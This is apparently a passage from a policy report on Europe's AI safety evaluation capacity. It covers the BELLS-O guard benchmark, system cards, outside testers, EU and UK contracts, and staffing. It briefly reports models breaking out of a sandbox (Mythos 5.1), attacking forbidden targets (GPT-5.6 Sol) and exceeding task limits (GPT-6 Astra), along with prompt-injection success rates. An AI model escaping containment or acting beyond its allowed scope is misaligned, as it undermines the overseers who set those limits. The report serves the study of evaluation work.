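Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-alarm rate depends on how BELLS-O labels prompts. BELLS-O counts a harmless question as harmless even when it is wrapped in the language of a jailbreak. A bank that wants to block anything that looks like an attack might consider many of those alarms correct. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who rarely write like this.

The team caught a less obvious problem before publishing its ranking. In an early run, a small Mistral model came first with about 97%, but another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After a model from outside the test reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

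BELLS-O uses single prompts and answers, not long conversations, agents or real traffic, and its jailbreak results come from one run. It also leaves out the classifiers that Anthropic builds around its own models, because nobody else can buy them. The benchmark is a good guide for a company or ministry choosing a filter, but it gives little evidence of how well the safeguards on a new frontier model work.

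The most important sign that people outside CeSIA value the work is a grant from UK AISI, a government body that has its own testers and thought the project worth funding. The OECD also lists the *BELLS* benchmark in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but a listing takes the OECD very little effort.

### Teaching and the call for red lines

Much of CeSIA's other work is teaching. According to *Announcing CeSIA*, the founders created the ML4Good bootcamps, which others had repeated about a dozen times by 2024. They also taught accredited courses on AI safety at the École normale supérieure in Paris and in MVA, a French master's programme, and were turning the material into a textbook. This could matter a lot for the long-run supply of European researchers, but the number of courses doesn't show how many students went on to work in the field.

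CeSIA also campaigns. In September 2025 it helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must not cross. Many prominent scientists and politicians signed it, which is evidence that CeSIA can bring people together but not that it can test a model.

### Does advocacy weaken technical credibility?

A reasonable objection to tests run by groups that campaign for limits on AI is that these groups get more attention when a test goes badly, and they have some freedom over what to measure and how to present it. Developers may also worry that such a group will use a bad result against them, which gives them a reason not to share an unreleased model. The objection applies more strongly to SaferAI's ratings than to BELLS-O, because choosing criteria and weights partly reflects a view about how companies ought to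 behave.

Governments consult SaferAI and CeSIA because the two groups work on questions that officials have to answer. For example, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues say that experts have not agreed on what they are. An official who must judge a company's risk model will probably learn more from SaferAI than from a university group with a better publication record in computer vision. BELLS-O is also easy for a regulator to use, since its categories of harm include three of the Code's four systemic risks.

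Policy relevance explains why a ministry would call SaferAI or CeSIA, but it doesn't make their results correct. A better test is how the groups handle awkward findings, and both have a fairly good record. CeSIA's 2026 benchmark partly overturned the main result of its 2025 paper, and CeSIA researcher Mariaccia co-wrote both. SaferAI published the large gap between its human and simulated experts when it could have reported only the probabilities, which matched well. On this evidence, campaigning is a poor reason to dismiss BELLS-O. The G42 case is a better reason to be careful with the ratings, and it concerns advising companies more than advocacy.

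### Compared with METR and Apollo Research

Both groups are small. CeSIA has a team of seven, and the papers on the ratings and the cyber models list 12 people who worked at SaferAI, two of whom had left by publication. Two long technical reports in a few months is a lot of work for a team that size. SaferAI manages it partly by working with outside experts, and more than half of the cyber report's 20 authors work elsewhere, at organisations such as RAND, Cisco and CISPA.

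The biggest difference from METR is that SaferAI and CeSIA have mostly worked with things that are open to everyone, such as published policies, benchmark scores and filters that any company can use. METR is better known for testing frontier models directly, as is Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. METR has also studied company policies. METR (2025) described what developers' safety policies have in common, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development, but did not score them. Using public material lets SaferAI and CeSIA criticise developers without their permission, but it makes their main products poor evidence of how well either group would test an unreleased model.

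## Which European tests and testers developers use

The documents a developer publishes at release can show whose tests it uses and whom it trusts with an unreleased model. Across seven releases in 2026, Anthropic used at least two benchmarks from continental Europe, but no outside tester on record for Anthropic or OpenAI is known to work from there.

The sample consists of releases from February to November with a public record of outside testing, five by Anthropic and two by OpenAI. It includes Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but its latest OpenAI model is GPT-6 Astra from September. It leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google and Meta are also missing, so the results describe only two companies. Google's absence matters because its Zurich office may well give it closer ties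 to ETH.

### Benchmarks from Zurich and Lausanne

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers 35 tests in its chapter on capabilities, counting different versions of a benchmark as one test. Two of them come from Swiss universities. INCLUDE, from a team led by EPFL researchers, uses questions from local exams in 44 languages. ArXivMath uses questions drawn from recent research papers. It almost certainly comes from the MathArena team at ETH Zurich, which runs a benchmark of the same name.

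Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic had dropped seven of the 35 tests, among them INCLUDE, and added five, but it kept ArXivMath.

| | Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the capabilities chapter | 35 | 33 |
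| Tests that the other card lacks | 7 | 5 |
| Benchmarks with lead authors in continental Europe | ArXivMath, INCLUDE | ArXivMath |
| Separate section for AgentDojo or PostTrainBench | No | No |

These are minimum figures, because it is hard to establish who made some of the newer tests and because counting only lead authors leaves out smaller contributions. For example, the Canadian company Cohere led the work on Global MMLU, a multilingual exam that appears in both cards, but EPFL researchers co-authored it.

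Anthropic may have dropped INCLUDE only to shorten the chapter, since it kept two other multilingual tests, so the omission is weak evidence about INCLUDE's quality. More important for this comparison, ArXivMath and INCLUDE test mathematics and languages, not safety. Their use shows that Anthropic finds Swiss benchmarks useful in those subjects, but not that it relies on Swiss judgement about danger.

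### Why Gray Swan and not AgentDojo?

AgentDojo and PostTrainBench are closer to safety, and both cover subjects developers clearly care about. But neither has its own section in these two Anthropic cards, though either might appear under a more general heading.

Both companies use another outside benchmark for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with OpenAI's own automated attacker and tests by Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't mention AgentDojo. Anthropic reports results on an external benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection, which is presumably Gray Swan's, since Gray Swan has a benchmark with the same name.

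Gray Swan took its 1,810 attacks from competitions it held in the first half of 2026, in which people tried to trick AI agents. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra seems to do much better against OpenAI's own attacker, resisting 99.79% of its attempts.

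Most of that difference could come from the way of counting. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.994¹⁵ ≈ 8.6%

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the two tests use different attacks, but it shows how a persistent attacker can get through a defence that almost always works. Gray Swan's test is still useful to OpenAI because failures on OpenAI's own test fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, or about two in every thousand attempts, which leaves very little room to measure whether the next model is better.

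The attacks that came with AgentDojo date from 2024. Developers may now find them too easy, or suspect that models have seen them in training. For the benchmark to stay useful, somebody has to keep adding new attacks. MathArena's team continually adds new questions, and MathArena is the continental benchmark that stayed in use from July to September. This is a guess based on a handful of cases, but a university may need to keep updating a test if it wants developers to go on using it.

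PostTrainBench has different competitors. In the chapter on whether its models could automate AI research, Anthropic relies on its own CoBench benchmark, other internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and outside testing, for which it names METR.

### Running someone's test and letting someone test

A developer that uses a public benchmark can also change it without its authors' knowledge. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, asks models to break into computer systems and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and put a second flag in the surrounding test software, where models shouldn't look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these forbidden targets in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI didn't need the original researchers' help to do this, so its use of ExploitGym is evidence of their skill but not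 of a relationship with them.

Developers have to place a good deal of trust in outside testers. Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of a model, including some that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A stolen login to such a version would be much more useful to a criminal than an ordinary account.

The tester also has to contain the model. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was running, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a similar breach could expose other research at a university that runs such tests on shared servers.

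Developers also risk a tester publishing something awkward. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, used this estimate to criticise Anthropic for deciding that its new model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development as reassuring. Anthropic nevertheless let METR test Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, which is fairly strong evidence of METR's standing.

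Testers also have to fit in with the developer's timetable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI addressed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but UK AISI was unable to test the final version properly. OpenAI relied on its own campaigns with outside attackers instead. A university whose staff also have to teach would probably find it harder to fit in with such a timetable than a government institute with deep expertise.

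### The testers on record

The table lists the seven releases in order and names the outside testers on record for each.

| Release | Outside testers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs | UK, UK, US |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | UK |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | UK |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR | US |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo Research | US, UK, UK |
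| Claude Opus 5.5 | No names in the card's summary | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design | UK, US, not established |

Some of these rows rest on developers' own cards and others on outside articles. An earlier Anthropic card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6 from February, has a section each on UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has a section on UK AISI's tests of the cyber safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, the names of UK AISI and Apollo Research come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group. The last row relies on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

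UK AISI appears in five of the seven rows, far more often than anyone else. For Opus 5, it tested both the model's ability to attack simulated computer networks and its alignment with its developer's intentions. For GPT-6 Astra, it found that the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its task, even when the task's limits were explicit. Developers have good reasons to want to learn about such behaviour before their customers discover it.

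Andon Labs comes closest to being a continental European tester. It is known for tests in which an AI agent runs a small business, such as a vending machine. Its founders are Swedish, but it works mainly from San Francisco, so it counts as American here. The French researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that appears in both of the Anthropic cards above, and an American foundation now runs it. Both cases show that Europeans can do work that developers value, but neither helps a European government that needs the people and their equipment nearby.

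Irregular, an Israeli security company, has also tested GPT-6 Astra, but it isn't in the table because its report doesn't make clear whether it tested the model before release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. The score for avoiding detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that the model could be a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. CISPA's researchers know this field well, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to fully explain continental Europe's absence from the table.

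### The Commission's view of where evaluators are

The European Commission came to a similar conclusion in July, writing in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "most leading entities" carrying out third-party evaluations before release are based outside the EU. The Commission considers it urgent to have some of this expertise and equipment inside the EU.

The statement concerns only the leading evaluators, so there could be many smaller ones in the EU. The Commission gives no list or count, and it had a reason to stress the shortage because the same plan proposes an EU evaluation capacity. But the seven releases support the claim. None of the five testers with an established base is in the EU; three are American and two are British.

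The result depends heavily on whether Europe includes the UK. Named testers appear twelve times in the table, and UK AISI and Apollo Research account for seven of those appearances. If Britain counts as European, Europeans do more than half of this work, but the known figure for continental Europe alone is zero.

Government backing explains only part of the British lead. Both companies have also used Apollo Research, a private group that specialises in testing for deception. SaferAI and CeSIA don't offer a comparable service for unreleased models, and the university groups mostly publish benchmarks. Developers may not be using continental groups because they doubt them, or because few have offered to do this kind of testing. System cards don't show which explanation is right, since developers don't list the groups they turned down or those that never offered.

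European law is probably increasing the demand for outside testers. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to test their most capable models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. Developers must also send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, between Anthropic's July and September cards. In the July card, Anthropic only thanked its external testers. In the September card, it added that it engages them as part of its compliance framework and that their input contributes to its decisions about launching a model.

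The timing could be a coincidence, and the same framework covers a Californian law. Even so, Anthropic now has a legal reason to seek outside testing, and the testers it names are American and British. The Commission plans to propose criteria for qualified evaluators. If those criteria require a long record of testing unreleased models, they will favour the groups that already have one.

### What system cards leave out

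A continental group could have tested one of these models without appearing in the table. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't name the partner that saw the model leave its sandbox. In its summary for Opus 5.5, it mentions external testing that agreed with its own findings but doesn't name the testers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the three testers of Fable 5.2 after the word "including", so there may have been others.

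The table is even more likely to miss individuals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has a section on external red-teaming campaigns, and a doctoral student from Zurich or Saarbrücken could take part in one without the university getting credit. The table is therefore good evidence that UK AISI and METR have standing with developers, but weaker evidence that a particular continental group has none.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 itself, so even a tester with its own section in a card contributed only a small part of the evidence. A card may also print only part of a tester's findings, so a ministry that wants to judge a European group should ask for the group's full report, if the contract allows sharing it.

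Selective reporting also affects benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. The figures below are for individual tests and include partly met criteria.

| Developer's report | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3: questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
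| OpenAI, o3: long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4: best result for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro: best result for any test | 5 of 19 |

Different developers also reported the same benchmark differently, as with the virology test by SecureBio, an American non-profit. These reports are from 2025, and later ones may be better. But a benchmark's name in a card doesn't show that the developer ran the whole test, or ran it as intended. Adding Google to this comparison might also reveal less than hoped, if its reports are still so brief.

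Developers drop tests that are saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum. OpenAI has stopped using two of its older prompt-injection tests for this reason. It also thinks its own medical benchmark, HealthBench, which is little more than a year old, is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1's result on a simulated influence campaign as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated.

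A useful European benchmark can therefore still disappear from system cards. Counting only the latest cards favours new tests over ones that developers relied on for years. The cards from 2024 and 2025 would give a fairer measure of AgentDojo's use, because agents were still failing many of its tasks then.

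## Where governments buy or invite European expertise

The British government and the AI Office have both hired SaferAI for its judgement on risk. Researchers from Paris and Tübingen also helped lead the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissions to inform governments worldwide. Continental Europeans therefore have more standing with governments than the list of developers' testers suggests. But the evidence comes from small contracts and a handful of people, and ETH Zurich has no known part in this work.

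### The British contract with SaferAI

*Justification* (2025), published on the British government's contracts website, Find a Tender, records an award to SaferAI on 2 October 2025 for a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". The buyer was a purchasing team that serves both the energy department and the science and technology department, which runs UK AISI. The price was £63,542.92 before tax. At an assumed £800 a day, that pays for about 80 days of work, enough for a short review by two or three people.

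The subject of the contract matters more than the price. UK AISI appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases more often than any other outside tester, and it has deep expertise. It presumably had to show SaferAI how it reaches its conclusions, and it risked an unwelcome report. A government has little reason to do this unless it values the reviewer's opinion.

Officials awarded the contract to SaferAI without opening it to competition, so it submitted the only tender. They said only one supplier could provide the service because of an "absence of competition for technical reasons". In the form's space for an explanation, they just repeated that phrase.

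Other British contracts show how little the phrase "technical reasons" can mean. In Find a Tender's *International Resource* (2025), officials gave technical reasons for awarding £720,000 to the Montreal institute Mila, which was to recruit and pay the people who produce the International AI Safety Report. This time they explained that Mila was a global leader in AI safety research, but also that the writers had to be accountable to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. A minister had already appointed him, and Mila is his institute, so the reasons were partly administrative. According to another notice on Find a Tender, only Faculty, a British AI company, could supply certain services "owing to technical reasons".

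SaferAI can hardly have been the only organisation able to do the review. People at RAND and CISPA helped write SaferAI's own cyber risk models, so they could probably have reviewed AISI's methods too. More likely, officials had already decided they wanted SaferAI and saw no point in holding a competition for such a small contract. Their choice is still decent evidence of SaferAI's standing, because they were free to choose someone else, but it doesn't show that SaferAI would have beaten other bidders.

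UK AISI does hold competitions for larger contracts. According to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 organisations bid for a contract to support its research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation based in Eastbourne, won the contract, which is worth £5 million, almost 80 times as much as SaferAI's. Officials didn't publish the losing bidders' names, so it is unclear whether any continental group bid.

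An award notice also comes before the work, so it can't show whether AISI found the review useful. A second contract would be better evidence, as would a change of method that AISI credited to SaferAI. AISI has paid at least one other French group, CeSIA, through a grant for its BELLS-O benchmark.

### Who won the AI Office's tender

The AI Office also pays outsiders for technical help. Its main tender is worth €9,080,000 and is divided into six lots, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists five lots for particular risks and a sixth for software to test AI agents.

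The contractors for the five risks have broadly the same tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office on how the harm could come about and how much risk is too much
- build new tests that stay private to the Commission
- adapt existing public tests
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing the risk
- brief officials regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards
- carry out complex evaluations on demand, including uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task

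The AI Act allows the Commission to restrict the availability of a model, so a contractor's findings could have serious consequences for a developer.

| Lot | Leader | Other members | Subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (US) | SecureBio (US), SaferAI (France) | GovAI (UK), Nemesys Insights and Equistamp (countries not established) |
| Cyber offence | Capgemini (France) | Wavestone (France), LNE (France) | None named |
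| Loss of control | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Harmful manipulation | Not found | Not found | FAR.AI (US) |
| Sociotechnical risks | Not stated | Technopolis (several countries), TNO (Netherlands), Algorithm Audit (Netherlands), WIK-Consult (Germany), Spark (country not established) | Not stated |
| Software for testing agents | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The three lots with known winners involve eleven organisations, excluding subcontractors. Four are French, two American, two Dutch and one German, and the other two have no clear home country. The only known leaders are an American non-profit and a French company. These counts are approximate because Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) names the group's collaborators without stating who leads or which are subcontractors.

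Continental Europeans are a minority in the consortium for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI describes its expertise as safety research and red-teaming, SecureBio's as the assessment of biological threats, and SaferAI's as governance and risk modelling. SaferAI therefore helps work out what could go wrong and how likely it is, while the two American members bring most of the experience with models and biology. This division of work fits SaferAI's record and is consistent with how few continental groups have published tests of dangerous capabilities.

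SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI models. American and European officials can compare their results more easily if both use SecureBio's tests. The drawback is that the Commission depends on specialists from the country whose companies it regulates.

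The consortium for the cyber lot is entirely French. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* names two large consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. SaferAI's most detailed published risk models are about cyber attacks, and CISPA specialises in computer security, but neither is named as a member. They may have bid and lost, or they may not have bid.

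None of the eleven organisations is named as an outside tester in the seven Anthropic and OpenAI releases from 2026. The winners of the other three lots are not public and might include some of the named testers, since a group such as Apollo Research would be a natural bidder for the lot on loss of control. For now, the people the AI Office pays for advice and the people developers trust with unreleased models are largely different. The contractors may have to win developers' respect while already working for the regulator.

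A contract from the AI Office is weaker evidence of standing than one from the UK government, because the AI Office is European and has political reasons to support European suppliers. However, the Commission chose an American leader for one of the most sensitive lots, so it did not simply favour Europeans. That makes SaferAI's place in the same group a little stronger as evidence of its standing.

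### Why are there no universities?

None of the eleven is a university. ETH Zurich, the University of Tübingen and its neighbouring institutes are not among them, and Leiden and Oxford appear only through individual academics who work with Technopolis's group.

Poor research is an unlikely explanation. Groups in Zurich and Tübingen have built tests that researchers elsewhere use, and a Tübingen researcher had a leading role in the International AI Safety Report at about the time of this tender. Nationality rules don't seem to explain it either. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, was able to lead one of the lots, so the rules can't have been very strict about where bidders come from, although it may have bid through a European entity.

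The nature of the work probably put universities off. EU research money usually reaches them as grants, as with ELSA, which leave researchers free to publish, but here the Commission is buying a service. It wants the new tests kept private, so a doctoral student who spent a year building one might not be able to publish a paper on it. Regular briefings and evaluations on demand are also easier for a consultancy to provide than for a professor who has to teach.

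The money is modest too. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years. Six organisations, including subcontractors, share the first lot, so an equal split would give each about €84,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher. The real amounts surely differ, but few laboratories would reorganise their work for a sum that size.

The contractors can also use a university's tests without involving the university, because one of their tasks is to adapt public tests. The AI Office could use AgentHarm or AgentDojo in its assessments without giving the researchers who built them a contract or any say in how officials interpret the scores.

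All this is inferred from the tasks and the budget. A list of bidders would show whether any university applied and lost. Without that list, the universities' absence is weak evidence about their competence.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. UK AISI provides the secretariat, and Bengio chairs it. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence on what general-purpose models can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks, but make no policy recommendations.

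The table counts people by the institution listed next to their name.

| Role | People | Known to be at institutions in the EU, Switzerland or Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | 2 | 1 (Inria, France) |
| Chapter leads | 3 | 2 (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, SaferAI) |
| Core writers | 4 | 1 (KIRA Center, Berlin) |
| Writing group | 24 | 1 (Maastricht University) |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 4 (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Inria, Linköping University, University College Dublin) |
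| Total | 57 | 9 |

Three of the five people who led the writing work at EU institutions, but only six of the other 52 do, and none of the 57 is known to work in Switzerland or Norway. The table lists nobody from ETH Zurich, CISPA or CeSIA. Five people are too few to support a general claim about Europe, but leading a chapter takes far more work and judgement than commenting on a draft. These three appointments are therefore better evidence than a larger number of minor roles would be.

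Two of the three chapter leads come from groups in this comparison. Maksym Andriushchenko oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. His earlier work on AgentHarm and PostTrainBench made him a sensible choice for that subject. The other, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, was also the first author of the group's cyber risk models.

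Bernhard Schölkopf, also of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, was a senior adviser to both the 2025 and 2026 editions. He is one of Europe's best-known machine-learning researchers, but he made his name with work on learning algorithms and causality, so his invitation probably reflects his general scientific reputation more than work on frontier safety. A ministry that needs someone to test a model would probably learn more from Andriushchenko's appointment than from Schölkopf's.

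The British contract with Mila makes Bengio responsible for selecting the writers and senior advisers. Their roles are therefore evidence of their standing with Bengio, a leading scientist whom a British minister appointed, and only indirectly of their standing with governments. He also had to assemble a large team from many countries, so the need for geographical balance may have helped some Europeans get selected.

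Reviewing a draft is a much smaller sign of trust. SaferAI reviewed the 2025 edition and was one of about 30 civil-society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition. The 2026 reviewers also included national academies, policy institutes and Algorithm Audit, one of the two Dutch members of Technopolis's group. More notably, SaferAI went from reviewing the 2025 edition to having an employee lead a chapter of the 2026 edition.

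Work on the report is still poor evidence that someone can test unreleased models. Its writers assess other people's research, most of it public. That takes the broad knowledge and good judgement that officials also need from an adviser, but not secure computers or experience of attacking a model with its safeguards off.

### Experts and national representatives

More than 30 countries and international organisations also nominate representatives to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on the draft. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, represents Germany, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026).

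Germany nominated Krüger, so his seat is good evidence that the German government trusts him or his institution, DFKI, but it doesn't show what Britain or China thinks of DFKI. The same applies to the representatives of France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the EU. Counting panel members among the chosen experts would make Europe look stronger simply because it contains many countries.

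Krüger used the occasion to argue that Germany needs its own AI safety institute to advise the federal government. He thinks other major AI nations are a step ahead. He runs a large research centre that could benefit from such an institute, so he has a stake in the matter. But he has a point that a seat on an advisory panel doesn't replace permanent staff who test models.

Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries that nominated someone, but they introduce the list with "including", so it may be incomplete. If the United States nominated no one, a role in the report would probably count for less with the American government than with the governments that took part. It may count for more with American companies, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft, and many of the writers work at American universities and institutes.

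### Research ties with China and the United States

The report also puts Europeans in contact with Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing are senior advisers, as is Schölkopf, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, belongs to the writing group. China also nominated a member of the advisory panel. These shared listings are only modest evidence of a relationship, because people on the same list may not have worked closely together.

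This section does not examine several more direct ties: American grants to continental safety groups, joint safety papers with Chinese researchers, and European scientists' participation in expert dialogues between the United States and China. It therefore provides no basis for conclusions about them.

Figures do exist for joint research on AI as a whole. *AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, found 36,951 English-language papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in China and one in the EU, Norway, Switzerland or the UK. British researchers took part in about 47% of them. The remaining papers, roughly 19,600, must each have had an author in continental Europe. The Technical University of Munich contributed to 1,348 papers, and ETH Zurich to more than 1,000.

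These large numbers are a poor measure of Europe's standing with China on AI safety. The papers cover every kind of AI research, and computer vision is among the most common subjects. MERICS found that individual researchers and their groups drive most of this work, usually without a formal partnership between institutions. Many of the authors at European universities are probably Chinese students or postdocs, so a joint paper may show only that a Chinese researcher studied or worked in Europe. The data end in 2022, before most of the growth in frontier AI safety research.

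Chinese ties could count against a university when an American developer or agency decides whether to share a restricted model. MERICS linked 16,386 of the joint papers, about 44%, to Chinese institutions that the military controls or has close ties with. Many of these papers have harmless subjects, such as medicine or the environment, and MERICS advises judging each project separately instead of cutting ties. A developer's security team may not check each project, so ETH Zurich or Munich could face harder questions than SaferAI for reasons that have little to do with how well their researchers test models.

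## People, money and computing power

Continental universities can afford the computing for many of the tests that government institutes run on frontier models. Hiring is harder, at least for the AI Office, which went more than two years without a lead scientific adviser.

### Do researchers stay in Europe?

To judge whether Europe can sustain its research, it would help to know how many people with doctorates in this field from Zurich or Tübingen still work on the continent five years later. Somebody could estimate this by tracking each author's affiliation from year to year, using the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 conference classification. Without such a count, a drain of talent to California is plausible but unproven. Stories about individual moves are weak evidence because a departure to a famous company gets more attention than a decision to stay.

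Public employers' pay and hiring are easier to compare. According to Farrell (2026), *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, UK AISI can pay technical experts double the usual civil-service salary by counting the cost as research and development, under capital spending. It also has a faster approval process for hiring.

UK AISI's job adverts support the claim, but only for senior staff. *Research Engineer* puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. *Research Scientist*, another UK AISI advert, copied on IT Jobs Watch, gives the split at the highest level: a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, which together come to 2.1 times the base. UK AISI pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone, so with the pension included, the package is about 1.9 times what it would be without the allowance.

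The research scientist post also requires a security clearance, for which applicants must have lived in the UK for at least two years. Someone who has just finished a doctorate in Tübingen would normally be ineligible. British salaries are therefore probably less of a threat to continental groups than those at American companies, which pay much more than the public sector.

The AI Office offers its technology specialists less job security. Farrell explains that, as of April 2026, their contracts came up for renewal every year and could last six years at most. This may not bother a postdoctoral researcher used to short contracts, but a professor in Zurich would have to give up a permanent job. *AI Preparedness*, a policy report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that bureaucracy and pay limits forced the AI Office to settle mostly for more junior staff, while UK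 AISI recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months.

CFG campaigns for governments to hire more experts, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Farrell thinks the AI Office's current experts have unusual knowledge of frontier AI. The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but that includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so the total doesn't show whether the office has enough experts.

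### Two senior posts at the AI Office

The AI Office opened in mid-2024 without a head of AI safety or a chief scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). These two posts probably matter most for testing frontier models. The adviser's duties include a particular focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to the job advert quoted by Euronews (2025).

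The AI Office had no head of AI safety for about 18 months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy. The AI Office depends even more on its scientific adviser for technical judgement because a policy specialist runs the safety unit.

The adviser's post was still empty in late April 2026. Farrell thought its heavy responsibility had probably put people off. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Abate is a professor of verification and control, a field that develops mathematical ways of checking that a system stays within set limits. This expertise should help him judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, but attacking a language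 model to find its weaknesses is a different skill. His appointment shows the Commission can attract a senior scientist, although he came from a British university.

In June the Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise it for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Ten of them belong to ELLIS, which considers this a sign of its standing at the forefront of AI research. Their appointment is some evidence that European officials value these researchers. But ELLIS lists one of the ten, Abate, under Oxford and as representing Italy, so nationality may have played a part in the selection.

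### Who pays for the research

The groups in this comparison have very different kinds of funding. If the ELLIS Institute Tübingen divided its €100 million equally among its dozen research areas, AI safety would get a little over €800,000 a year for ten years. The actual split may be quite different, but long-term funding on this scale lets a group hire people before it knows which model they will test. ELSA's EU funding, by contrast, ran only until August 2026.

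American philanthropy also funds a good deal of safety research. In the 2026 conference classification, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. That is about 5% of the papers whose full text the team could search, and about a fifth of those with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. The philanthropic funders credited next most often are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

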